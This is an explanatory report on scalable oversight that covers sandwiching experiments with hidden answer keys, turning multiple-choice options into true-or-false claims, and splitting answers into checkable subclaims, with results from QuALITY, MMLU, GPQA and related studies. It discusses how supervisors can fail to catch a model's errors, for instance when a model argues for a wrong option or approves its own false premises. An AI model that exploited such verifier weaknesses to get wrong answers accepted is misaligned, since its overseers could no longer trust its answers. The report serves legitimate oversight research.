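# Decomposing multiple-choice answers into verifiable subclaims for scalable oversight

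## Why an answer might be checked as a claim

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that its supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. Developers train and correct language models by having people label examples, rank outputs and point out mistakes, which depends on those people being able to tell a good output from a bad one. Most people cannot do this on a hard question of law or chemistry, and a model's wrong answer may look just as good to them as a right one.

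One proposed way around the difficulty is to have the supervisor check an answer in smaller parts. On a multiple-choice question, a model's chosen option becomes a claim ("this option is the correct answer"). A model breaks this claim into smaller claims that are easier to check, and the supervisor accepts or rejects the answer based on the verdicts on these. Developers can also use the verdicts as feedback to train the models.

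### Tests with a hidden answer key

Oversight is hard to study because an experimenter needs to know the right answer to tell whether the supervisor judged correctly, and nobody knows it on the tasks that matter most. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts mark the results at the end.

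*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) simplified the design by replacing the experts with an existing multiple-choice test. The experimenter keeps the answer key from the supervisor, and every answer is clearly right or wrong. This makes the setup somewhat less realistic, since real work is seldom a question with four options and one agreed answer.

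Three tests come up repeatedly in this research. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) has 6,737 four-option questions on stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Specialists wrote GPQA's 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not reveal the answers.

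Experiments can create a supervisor who struggles with the questions by limiting reading time on QuALITY or by using non-experts on GPQA. QuALITY readers who had the whole text and no time limit reached 93.5% by majority vote, but when Pang and colleagues gave annotators 45 seconds per question, most of them chose a wrong answer on about half the questions. On GPQA, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts scored 65%, while skilled people from outside the field scored 34% after an average of more than half an hour with web access. Guessing would give 25%. *Safetywashing* (2024) lists both tests as common choices for oversight experiments.

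Models have since outgrown GPQA. GPT-4 scored 39% around the time the test came out. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard for a 198-question subset that experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not, has the best model at 95.45% as of 1 September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, because the scores have saturated. (The experts' 65% is for the full set, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

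A score of 95.45% means about nine wrong answers in 198. That leaves very few real errors to test whether a supervisor catches any, and an expert has little room to outperform the model. An experimenter can still use the answer key with a weaker model, or instruct a strong model to argue for a wrong option. Both setups are further from the case of real concern, in which a strong model makes a mistake of its own and nobody has the answer key.

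### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of sandwiching. They hired ten people, five for MMLU and five for QuALITY, and gave them a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant trained to be helpful. Participants could ask the assistant anything. On QuALITY they had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, while the assistant had the full text. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then 100 more alone.

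| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 written-out attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tests, people with an unreliable assistant did much better than either people or the assistant alone. The researchers interpreted this result cautiously. They had excluded the strongest participant in each group because these two scored 84% and 89% without help, too high to represent a weak supervisor. They had also shown participants the correct answer after every question, which no real supervisor would get. Confidence overstated accuracy, since the pooled MMLU vote was right 81% of the time when it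 reached the maximum confidence of 99%.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) later questioned where the gain came from. In *Confirmation Bias*, they counted the messages participants sent to the assistant in the transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages before a right answer and 5.60 before a wrong one, and they did best on questions where they had not consulted the assistant. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not.

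The message counts do not settle the question, since people also ask more about harder questions. A rough calculation shows how much such a strategy could raise a person's score. Suppose a person knows some of the MMLU answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. If she scores 57.2%, she knows about 43% of the answers. If she answers those herself and copies the model on the rest, where it is right 57.2% of the time, she scores about 76%. The participants scored 75.4%. The calculation assumes that what the person knows is unrelated to what the model knows, which is probably too generous, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that skill at catching the model's errors explains very little of the participants' score. The strategy also stops being useful once the model knows everything the person knows.

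The same researchers then tested unstructured conversation again under tighter control, as described in the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025). They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban (a constructed language), and chose the questions so that the model, an early GPT-3.5, was right on exactly three of the four. People scored 55% alone and 71% with the model, below the 75% they would have got by copying its answers every time.

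Participants correctly overruled the model in 72 of the 192 cases where its direct answer was wrong, though in 20 of these the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. The overall score implies that they also ended up wrong on roughly a hundred questions that the model had got right. The participants were crowd workers who each answered a handful of questions, so the result does not overturn the 2022 figures, but it shows that being able to question a model freely does not guarantee a gain.

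In the 2022 study, participants working on MMLU found it useful to ask the assistant separately whether each option was true or false, starting a fresh conversation each time, and to look for inconsistencies. This is evidence for the method, but *Confirmation bias* weakens it somewhat, because its participants received the same advice and still did worse than the model.

On QuALITY, participants asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the story for it. It seems likely that they gained by checking small things against the text, although in 2022 they were also better readers than the model. Deferring to the model when their own knowledge ran out does not explain the gain well, because they had no prior knowledge of the stories, and Recchia and colleagues found no link on QuALITY between the number of messages and accuracy.

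### From a letter to a claim

This report uses one invented example throughout. The passage is short so that the reader can check everything, but it is meant to be part of a story that the supervisor has no time to read.

> The foreman at the harbour had hidden a report on a cracked crane. Mara came across it in his desk one evening. A yard across the bay had offered her better pay that month, and she had turned the offer down. The next morning she quit.

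The question is why Mara quit her job, and the options are (A) better pay, (B) the hidden report, (C) illness and (D) the harbour's closure. A model returns the letter B.

A supervisor who has not read the story can do little with the letter alone. She can answer the question herself, if she is able to, or trust the model. She cannot tell whether the model found the report in the story or picked B by luck, which would happen a quarter of the time if it guessed at random. If the model had answered A, she could not see where it went wrong, even though the error is specific: Mara did get an offer, and she declined it.

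Both letters are easier to examine when written out as claims. The *root claim* states that a particular option is the correct answer. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) use this form on QuALITY, where the root claim names the candidate answer, the question and the passage. A *subclaim* is a smaller statement offered to help support a larger one, and a claim's *decomposition* is the set of subclaims that should together establish it. Here is one decomposition for B and one for A.

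| Label | Claim | True? |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | **"The hidden report" is the correct answer to why Mara quit** | **Yes** |
| B1 | The foreman hid a report on a cracked crane | Yes |
| B2 | Mara learned of the hidden report before she quit | Yes |
| B3 | Nothing else in the passage accounts for her quitting | Yes |
| **A** | **"Better pay" is the correct answer to why Mara quit** | **No** |
| A1 | Another employer offered Mara better pay | Yes |
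| A2 | Mara accepted the offer | No |

The simplest rule for combining the verdicts is that a claim is correct if all its supporting subclaims are correct, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes as a classic strategy. Under this rule, B passes and the case for A fails on A2, so the supervisor knows which sentence of the story to look up. But she has to check the right subclaim. If she checks only A1, she finds a true statement supporting a false answer, and she may well become more confident in A.

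Some subclaims are easier to check than others. B1 can be checked against one sentence, so it is a *leaf claim*, a claim simple enough to check directly without splitting it further. B3 is hardly a leaf, since it concerns the whole passage. One could split it into the statements that Mara did not leave for better pay, that she was not ill and that the harbour did not close. Repeated splitting produces a tree with the root claim at the top and leaf claims at the ends of the branches.

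The *verifier* is the person or model that judges a claim. The *oracle* is the verifier whose verdict on a leaf claim is treated as correct, although it can be mistaken. Guan and Hou used commercial language models as the oracle, with several independent checks of each leaf claim and a majority vote.

### From small judgements to a training signal

The idea of supervising a large task through many small judgements goes back at least to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Their proposal is for tasks too large for a person to perform or judge, such as managing the security of a big computer network. They assume that a person can split a piece of the task into clear smaller pieces (attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact) and can do the smallest pieces, such as deciding whether one line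 in a log file looks suspicious.

Training then starts with the smallest tasks, which the model learns from human demonstrations. Next, people split slightly larger tasks into pieces that the model can now solve, and they combine the solutions. The model trains on these combined solutions to learn to do the larger tasks without a person splitting them, and the cycle repeats with tasks of the next size.

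Christiano and Amodei tried this on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, with an algorithm in place of the human. The model performed about as well as one trained directly on the correct answers, though it had never seen those answers. This is evidence that a training signal can be built from pieces, but in these problems every piece was certain and the rule for joining them was exact. Neither is guaranteed for a question about why someone quit her job.

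Amplification splits a task to produce an answer, whereas this method starts with a proposed answer and splits the argument for it. The person or model doing the splitting may therefore have an incentive to make the answer look good, so some versions of the method add a debate in which a second model contests the argument.

To train on the verdicts, a developer has to turn them into a *reward*, a number that scores a model's output and that reinforcement learning adjusts the model to increase. If the reward depends only on the letter, a lucky guess of B gets the same reward as a B from a model that understood the story. A reward that depends on B1, B2 and B3 could in principle differ between the two.

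One common procedure for such training is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Guan and Hou used in the first attempt to train a debate of this kind on QuALITY. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt, scores each one and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes outputs that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose a model writes four decompositions of B, which earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the comparison gives no direction for training, however good or bad the decompositions are.

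## Turning each option into a true-or-false claim

The question about Mara has four options, so it yields four claims, which the verifier judges separately. A developer can word these claims in two ways, and the wording affects what the verifier has to decide.

### Two wordings

The root claim, as Guan and Hou word it, keeps the question and the option apart (a candidate "is the correct answer to question x about passage p"), so a program only has to fill in the blanks. The other wording merges the question and the option into a plain statement. *Entailer* (2022) describes a system that tries to prove each option in turn, and it converts "Is the sky (A) blue (B) yellow" into "The sky is blue" and "The sky is yellow". For option B in the Mara example, the two versions are:

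- **Root claim:** "The hidden report" is the correct answer to the question "Why did Mara quit her job?" about the passage.
- **Merged statement:** Mara quit her job because of the hidden report.

The passage never states Mara's reason, so the verifier has to infer it for both the merged statement and the root claim. That inference is enough to judge the merged statement. But the root claim also contains the words "the correct answer", which imply that no other option is better, and the verifier cannot judge that if she sees only one option.

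Suppose the test had a fifth option, (E) "something in the foreman's desk". The merged statement for E is true, since the report was in the desk. A test writer would still mark E wrong, because B is more informative. The root claim for E is therefore false, but a verifier who hasn't seen B can't know that.

The merged wording carries a different risk, that the converter will change the meaning. If it drops the "because" and turns option A into "Mara was offered better pay", a wrong answer becomes a true statement.

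In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) built two converters and recorded their mistakes. The rule-based one finds the question word, restores normal word order, inserts the answer and adds a preposition if one is missing. It produced the harmless error "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958". A neural network trained on human-written examples did better overall, but when given a question about when Johnson crashed into a wall, it produced a statement that he "shot into the wall". Both did worst on "which" questions, where the converter has to determine how much of the question to keep.

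A language model can now do this conversion when prompted. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) prompts a model to rewrite each option, right or wrong, as one affirmative statement that keeps as much of the original text as possible. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) adds a review step where a model rejects any rewritten statement that a reader could take as either true or false.

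### Questions that resist conversion

Even a faithful conversion can turn a wrong option into a true statement. Demszky and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 2,000 converted statements about film plots, half from right options and half from wrong ones. The workers rated over 90% of the statements from right options as more likely true than false, and about 80% of those from wrong options as unlikely to be true. Careless rating probably explains some of the remaining fifth, but some of it comes from how people write tests.

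An answer key shows only that one option is better than the others. When Pang and colleagues validated QuALITY, they asked readers whether a single choice was "the most correct", which leaves room for a second choice that is partly correct. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), writers argued for right and wrong QuALITY options and found that on some questions both answers could be correct, with one better or more complete.

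These cases are probably not rare. In a sample of 500 QuALITY questions, Pang and colleagues classed 33% as depending on which description is best and 28% as depending on interpretation. A question could count as both.

Some researchers filter questions by their wording. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) rejects questions that depend on their options, using warning signs such as "which of the following", "EXCEPT" and "best describes". *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test of graduate-level knowledge, screens out negated questions and questions with "most likely", because their wrong options often meet the question's condition too. Such filters miss questions like the one about Mara, whose wording gives no sign that option E would also be true.

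Negated questions can be converted, but if the converter drops the "not", the right answer becomes a false statement and the wrong answers become true ones. For example, if the question is "Which of these did not happen before Mara quit?" and the right option is illness, the correct statement is "Mara did not fall ill before she quit". The root-claim wording is safer here because it leaves the question unchanged.

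A verifier cannot judge "none of the above" without seeing the other options. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, had four models score each option separately on a scale from 0 to 100 and took the highest-scoring option as the answer. Their MMLU sample had 78 questions with an option that refers to the others, such as "all of the above". On these, separate scoring did 12 to 23 percentage points worse than showing the model all the options at once.

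A program could work out the verdict on an option like "none of the above" from the other verdicts, since that option is true exactly when every other option is false. The program's verdict would then be wrong whenever any of the others was wrong.

Options that differ only in degree can't be repaired this way. If a question asks which word best describes Mara's mood, and the options are "uneasy", "angry" and "appalled", a reader could accept all three. A developer can show the verifier the full list of options or leave the question out.

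### From K verdicts to one answer

If a question says "select all that apply", the K verdicts are the answer. *Sage* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics problems into a formal proof language, requires the solver of such a question to list every true option and no false one. For a single-answer question, it requires only a proof of the chosen option, which assumes that the others are false. A verifier who makes mistakes may accept two options or none on a single-answer question, so the developer needs a rule for both cases.

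Hu and Liu (2025), in *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision*, give a complete rule. They ask a model one true-or-false question per option and then proceed as follows:

- **Exactly one True:** return that option.
- **Several True:** drop the options marked False and ask again about the rest. If several are still True when the retries run out, have the model choose among them in the ordinary way.
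- **None True:** ask again about all the options. If the retries run out, have the model choose from the full list.

Suppose the verifier marks both A and B True, because she saw the offer of better pay and missed that Mara declined it. The rule removes C and D, and she then compares A with B. Hu and Liu treat a second True as a verifier mistake, which fits this case but would not fit option E, where both verdicts are right.

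Hu and Liu study images, using existing models without further training. The same model both selects and verifies, so the experiments do not test whether a weak supervisor can check a stronger model. The experiments are useful here because they directly compare per-option verdicts with ordinary selection.

In the RefCOCO tests, the model has to find the object that a phrase describes, and the options are boxes drawn by a separate detector. In Spatial-Map, it has to identify which direction one place on a map lies from another, and in Spatial-Grid, what is in a given cell of a grid. In BLINK-Jigsaw, it has to choose which of two tiles completes a picture. Hu and Liu added "neither" as a third option so that the model could not simply pick the more likely tile. They allowed no retries, so any result other than a single True led to a final selection. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy.

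| Task | One selection | Majority vote of repeated selections | True or false per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 62.1% | 63.6% | 71.7% |
| RefCOCO+ | 59.6% | 60.2% | 67.1% |
| RefCOCOg | 62.2% | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| Spatial-Map | 78.3% | 78.7% | 84.5% |
| Spatial-Grid (grid lines drawn in) | 92.2% | 93.7% | 95.0% |
| BLINK-Jigsaw | 51.6% | 45.2% | 52.8% |

Per-option verdicts did better on every task with a short list of options, but only by 1 to 10 points. Having the list mattered much more. GPT-4o scored 8.4% on RefCOCO when it had to give the coordinates of a box directly. A fifth task, finding a path through a maze, had no such list, so Hu and Liu had the model check each step of its own path, which raised accuracy from 68.7% to 75.7%.

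Hu and Liu also break the RefCOCO result down by the pattern of verdicts.

| Verdicts | Share of items | One selection | True or false per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one True | 41.0% | 72.4% | 80.8% |
| Several True | 45.5% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| None True | 11.0% | 54.8% | 54.8% |

On the remaining 2.5%, the detector had found no valid box. When each gain is weighted by its share of the items, almost two thirds of the improvement came from items where the model marked several boxes True. On those items it accepted an average of 4.2 boxes out of 7.0, although normally only one fits the description. So its verdicts worked mainly as a rough filter before a second selection. Such a filter is enough to raise a test score, but a supervisor who relied on a single True from this model would often accept a wrong answer.

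One remedy is to make the verifier stricter. On BLINK-Jigsaw, Hu and Liu told the model to answer False whenever it was uncertain, and accuracy rose from 52.8% to 56.8%. The test has only 150 items, so the gain is about six questions, although they ran each item eight times.

If the verifier is so strict that it rejects every option, the rule falls back on ordinary selection, and the answer is the same as it would be without the verifier. This fallback is a poor choice for oversight because it returns an answer the verifier has just rejected. When all four options are marked false, a supervisor would do better to withhold approval.

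The evidence from text is less favourable. Hanna and Feng found that scoring options separately gave no consistent gain on MMLU or a school science test. Ties were common, and the tie-breaking rule determined whether the answer was right on 5% of MMLU questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21% for Llama 3.1 8B. However, their method lacked the second round of comparison that produced most of the RefCOCO gain.

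In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested true-or-false verdicts on text more directly. For each model, they kept only the questions the model answered correctly in every order of the options, then asked about each option separately. On MMLU questions, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right options but also 27% of the wrong ones. For Llama 3 70B, the rates were 97% and 58%. Both are 2024 models, so newer models may well accept fewer wrong options, but even at GPT-4o's rate, a model will often mark more than one option true when a question has three wrong options.

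### Lost shortcuts and lost comparisons

Models can often find the right option without using the skill that a question is meant to test. Pang and colleagues trained a model that scored 43.3% on QuALITY from the questions and options without the stories, where guessing would give 25%. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models beat guessing even when they see only the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses this to detect flawed test items, flagging those that strong models can answer from the options alone.

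*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found that models scored 20 to 39 points higher on calculation problems when they picked from options than when they had to compute the answer. The comparison corrected for guessing and allowed a 20% margin of error on the computed answers.

Judging options separately removes the shortcuts that depend on seeing several at once. A verifier who sees only B cannot notice that it is the odd one out, reach it by ruling out the other three, or favour it for its position in the list. Position can sway weaker models. When Hanna and Feng rotated the options, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer at least once on 55% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 20%.

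Other shortcuts remain even when the verifier sees only one option. "The harbour's closure" may still sound like a plausible reason to quit. The verifier can also still test a proposed number by putting it back into the equation, but that is a legitimate way to check an answer.

It is less clear how much models rely on elimination. *AgMMU* (2025), a test about agricultural images, found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 5 to 10% when the number of options rose from four to six. It suggests elimination as a possible reason, but a guess is also less likely to be right with six options.

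Wang and colleagues have better evidence for the opposite view. They took questions that GPT-4o had always answered correctly and replaced the right option with "None of the above". A model that could rule out the three wrong options would have chosen the new one, but GPT-4o did so only 60% of the time on MMLU. Wang and colleagues suggest that models pick the least incorrect option without rejecting the rest. If so, the per-option format requires a judgement that the original test did not.

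Judging options separately also gives up the legitimate uses of comparison. A "best answer" question, for example, requires the judge to compare the options. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges on QuALITY learned less from a model arguing for one assigned answer than from a debate. Its explanations include that the judge does not know how strong the alternative is and cannot see the two arguments side by side.

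A developer can restore the comparison by listing the other options next to the claim, but this also restores the shortcuts. The developer can instead state the comparison as a separate claim, as in subclaim B3 about Mara ("Nothing else in the passage accounts for her quitting").

### What K checks cost

Judging four options separately takes four requests to the model, while ordinary selection takes one. On QuALITY, each request includes the whole article, so the model reads over 20,000 tokens per question. The requests can run at the same time, so the process takes no longer than ordinary selection unless another round is needed after the verdicts.

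Hu and Liu's method needs about 5.6 requests per item on RefCOCO, because images have five boxes on average and more than half of the items require a final selection. The majority vote they compare it with used three. The comparison is fairer on Spatial-Map, where the vote used five requests and the method needed four or five, and the method still beat the vote by about 6 points.

Keeping the judgements separate takes more work with human verifiers. A person who judges all four claims in a row has seen all four options by the end, so the task needs four people, and each has to read the story.

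A supervisor who only wants to accept or reject the model's own answer can check just that claim. Guan and Hou set up their debates this way, with each debate about a single candidate answer. Checking one claim instead of four takes a quarter of the work, but the supervisor doesn't learn whether the same verifier would have accepted another option just as readily.

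## Breaking a claim into subclaims and combining the verdicts

Breaking a model's answer into subclaims can let a supervisor judge smaller claims instead of one large one, but both the splitting and the combining of verdicts can fail. The subclaims may all be true without supporting the answer, and small mistakes add up over many verdicts.

### What a usable decomposition needs

Fact-checkers faced this problem before oversight researchers did. Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, hired people to break 1,200 political claims into yes-or-no questions. The researchers wanted each set to cover enough of the claim for a reader to judge it, without repeating questions. They also wanted each question to be clear and its answer to affect the reader's judgment.

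For checking an answer, four requirements matter. The table shows how a decomposition of option B in the Mara example can break each one.

| Requirement | Decomposition that breaks it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The subclaims together establish the claim | B1 and B2, without B3 | Both are true, but Mara may have quit for another reason |
| Every subclaim contributes | B1, B2, B3 and "The foreman worked at the harbour" | The extra subclaim is true whichever option is right, so checking it wastes effort |
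| Each subclaim makes sense on its own | "She came across it before that", in place of B2 | A verifier who sees only this sentence cannot tell who found what |
| Each subclaim is easier to check than the claim | "What Mara found in the desk made her quit", as the only subclaim | This is B again in other words |

A missing subclaim is the hardest fault to notice, because all the listed subclaims may be true. It is also the fault models were most prone to in 2022. Chen and colleagues separated literal questions, which follow from the wording of a claim, from implied ones. One claim was that Nancy Pelosi bought Tesla stock the day before an order on electric vehicles, and the implied question was whether this was insider trading. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the human examples recovered 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. When the researchers also gave it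 the fact-checkers' written explanation, it still recovered only half of the implied ones. B3 ("Nothing else in the passage accounts for her quitting") is an implied subclaim.

Newer models probably do better. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) found that questions from OpenAI's o4-mini covered about 89% of the subclaims in a dataset of Wikipedia claims. However, the model was given the evidence, and the paper does not report results for implied subclaims separately.

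Chen and colleagues did not require questions to make sense alone, since their readers could see the whole claim. The requirement matters when a different verifier judges each subclaim, and a small wording error is enough to violate it. In one test, GPT-3.5 rejected the statement "Vienna has one bishop named Melchior Klesl" because someone else holds the office today, but accepted it with "had" in place of "has".

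A subclaim can also contain an assumption that nobody checks. Roy Dipta and Ferraro give the example of a claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. A verifier who asks which film won has already assumed that Oscars were awarded that year, but none were. In the Mara example, the case for option A might include "The job Mara took across the bay paid better than the harbour". A verifier who looks up the pay will find the yard's offer and may pass the subclaim, even though Mara never took that job. Splitting the subclaim into "Mara took a job across the bay" and "That job paid better" exposes the error.

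Roy Dipta and Ferraro had a model rewrite its questions to remove such assumptions, and they report gains of 2 to 5% over checking the claim without questions. Most of the gain came from asking questions at all. In their main results, removing the assumptions changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. The assumptions are a real fault, but they seem to have been rare in their data, or the verifier often judged the claim correctly despite them.

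### How Entailer builds and scores a proof

*Entailer* describes a complete procedure for answering multiple-choice questions through subclaims, which it calls premises. The system, also named Entailer, dates from 2022 and uses one 11-billion-parameter language model to propose premises for a statement, score whether a statement is true, and score whether a set of premises would establish a statement if they were all true. Each score lies between 0 and 1. In its most thorough setting, the system handles a four-option question as follows.

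1. It turns each option into a statement, which gives four hypotheses.
2. For each hypothesis, it samples six sets of premises.
3. It scores every premise, and it scores the inference from each set to the hypothesis. It discards a set if any of these scores is below 0.5.
4. It multiplies the scores within each remaining set and keeps the set with the highest product.
5. It then treats each premise in that set as a new hypothesis and looks for premises that would support it. It keeps these only if their product is higher than the model's direct confidence in the premise. Otherwise the premise becomes a leaf.
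6. It stops when no further split raises a score, or at three layers. The scores of the lower layers feed into the products above them.
7. It returns the option whose hypothesis has the highest score.

In symbols, a hypothesis H with premises p₁ to pₙ gets the score

s(H) = s(p₁) × s(p₂) × … × s(pₙ) × e,

where e is the score of the inference. The product can never exceed e, so the system does not bother to expand a premise unless e is higher than its direct confidence in that premise. The four top hypotheses are an exception. Each must have at least one layer of premises, so that no option can win on the model's direct score alone.

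Entailer answered science questions from what its model had learned in training. Suppose it also had the passage about Mara, and the model scored B1, B2 and B3 at 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80 and the inference from them to B at 0.90. The product, 0.66, is B's score. The system then tries to split B3 into the three statements that rule out better pay, illness and closure. If these score 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98, with 0.95 for the inference, their product is 0.86. This is higher than B3's original 0.80, so the system keeps the new layer and B's score rises to 0.71. For option A, the model might score A2 ("Mara accepted the offer") at about 0.05, and the system would then discard that set of premises and look for others.

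The inference needs its own score, which is easy to overlook because the simple rule from the first section (a claim is correct if its subclaims are) assumes the inference is valid. In one of its failures, Entailer generated an argument that cooking food requires a fire, because cooking requires heating and fire can heat things. Both premises are true but the conclusion is false, so scoring only the premises would miss the error.

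Entailer's proofs led to the right option on 75.2% of 500 elementary science questions from OpenBookQA, the same score the model got by rating the four hypotheses directly. On QuaRTz, a test about how one quantity affects another, it scored 75.4% with proofs and 74.1% with direct ratings, which is not a significant difference. On a single graphics processor, proofs took about 80 seconds per question with one layer and about 360 seconds with up to three.

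So the splitting took a great deal of time and did not improve accuracy, though it did change answers. On 51 of the 500 OpenBookQA questions, the proof led to a wrong option where the direct score had led to the right one. Since the totals match, the proof must also have corrected a similar number of wrong answers. The developers traced 33% of the 51 errors to a false premise, 47% to faulty reasoning and 20% to flaws in the questions. Near-repeats of the hypothesis, which break the fourth requirement in the table above, alone accounted for 20% of the 51.

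The developers also say that splitting helps when a claim can be broken into easier ones. For example, the model was unsure whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, but it was confident that armour is metal and that metals conduct electricity. A plain fact, such as Jupiter being the largest planet, can't be split into anything easier.

Entailer was built to give reasons that a person can inspect. In a comparison of 100 explanations, people found that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs, against 34% for an earlier system. However, they saw only proofs of right answers, and a supervisor most needs to recognise bad proofs of wrong ones. The model also checked its own proofs, so if it wrongly judges a premise to be true, it may both propose and approve it.

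### Taking the subclaims from the question

Entailer writes a different set of premises for each option. A developer can instead derive the subclaims from the question, so that every answer is checked against the same list. Balepur, Huang and colleagues (2023) call this answer-based claim decomposition in *Mastering the ABCDs of Complex Questions*. GPT-3.5 first lists claims that must be true of the answer, leaving a blank where the answer goes. It then fills in its own answer, judges each claim separately as true or false, and reports the fraction it judged true.

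One question asked which American actress, born on 4 December 1964, starred in the film *Chaplin*. GPT-3.5 answered Robert Downey Jr. When it checked the subclaims, it correctly rejected the claim that he is an American actress and correctly accepted that he starred in the film, but it also accepted the birth date, which is wrong. The verdicts at least show a person which part of the question the answer fails to meet.

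Balepur and colleagues compared the fraction of true verdicts for right and wrong answers. These were open questions with no options to choose from.

| Questions | Claims judged true when the answer was right | Claims judged true when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (ordinary trivia) | 88.7% | 58.1% |
| HotpotQA, easy (combining facts) | 76.9% | 54.6% |
| HotpotQA, medium | 76.5% | 48.4% |
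| ObscureQA (expert-level trivia) | 61.3% | 49.4% |

Right answers satisfy more of the claims than wrong answers on every set, but wrong answers still satisfy about half. The gap shrinks to 12 points on the obscure questions, where the model has the least knowledge and a supervisor would most want help.

For questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, Balepur and colleagues also put the true answer through the same list of claims. Across TriviaQA and the easy HotpotQA questions, the true answer scored higher than the wrong one in 14 cases, lower in 16 and the same in 56. The fraction therefore gave almost no help in choosing between the two, which makes the result less encouraging for multiple choice. The gap in the table probably arises because wrong answers cluster on topics the model knows poorly, where it would also reject many claims about the true answer.

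The method also needs a question with several conditions. "Why did Mara quit her job?" contains only one condition, that she quit, and a blank for the reason, so there is nothing to split. Subclaims B2 and A2 appear only once someone proposes an answer and argues for it. A shared list is useful because a model cannot tailor it to the answer it is defending.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic break down the question instead of a candidate answer. For example, to determine whether Scooby Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch, their model first writes subquestions about what kind of animal he is, how big a Great Dane is and how big the pouch is. It answers each one in a separate context that leaves out the original question, then picks an option using all the answers together.

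On 1,200 questions from four multiple-choice tests, this method scored 81.8%, compared with 86.0% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning in one context. But its written reasoning had more influence on the final answer. When the researchers put a mistake into the reasoning, the answer changed 33.6% of the time, against 9.6% for ordinary reasoning. A misleading cue in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while it lowered the accuracy of ordinary reasoning by 11.3.

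This is useful to a supervisor, since there is little point in checking reasoning that does not affect the answer. A model that answers "How big is a Great Dane?" without seeing the options also cannot bias its reply towards one of them. But this approach gives the supervisor no claims to accept or reject and no rule for combining verdicts into an answer. A supervisor who had confirmed every subanswer would still have to check the last step, where the model uses the subanswers to choose an option.

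### How finely to split

The size of subclaim that a verifier judges most confidently depends on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) merged single facts into claims of two, four, eight and sixteen facts and gave them to several verifiers. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities a verifier assigns to "true" and to "false". An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that could look up evidence was most confident on single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident on claims containing four.

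Lu and colleagues then built a system that decides whether to split each subclaim in two or leave it alone. They trained it on the change in the verifier's confidence, not on whether the verdict was right. They report an average accuracy gain of 12 points on claims from PerplexityAI, a search assistant. They describe the gain on ChatGPT claims as negligible, but their results show a large loss on ChatGPT claims containing four facts.

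| Claims with four facts | Verifier's aid | Accuracy with four fixed ways of splitting | Accuracy with learned splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Retrieved evidence | 80.9–88.7% | 65.2% |
| ChatGPT | Worked examples | 83.5% | 75.0% |
| ChatGPT | None | 80.0–83.5% | 50.9% |
| PerplexityAI | Retrieved evidence | 40.6–60.1% | 66.4% |
| PerplexityAI | Worked examples | 37.8–39.2% | 46.4% |
| PerplexityAI | None | 37.8–39.2% | 42.1% |

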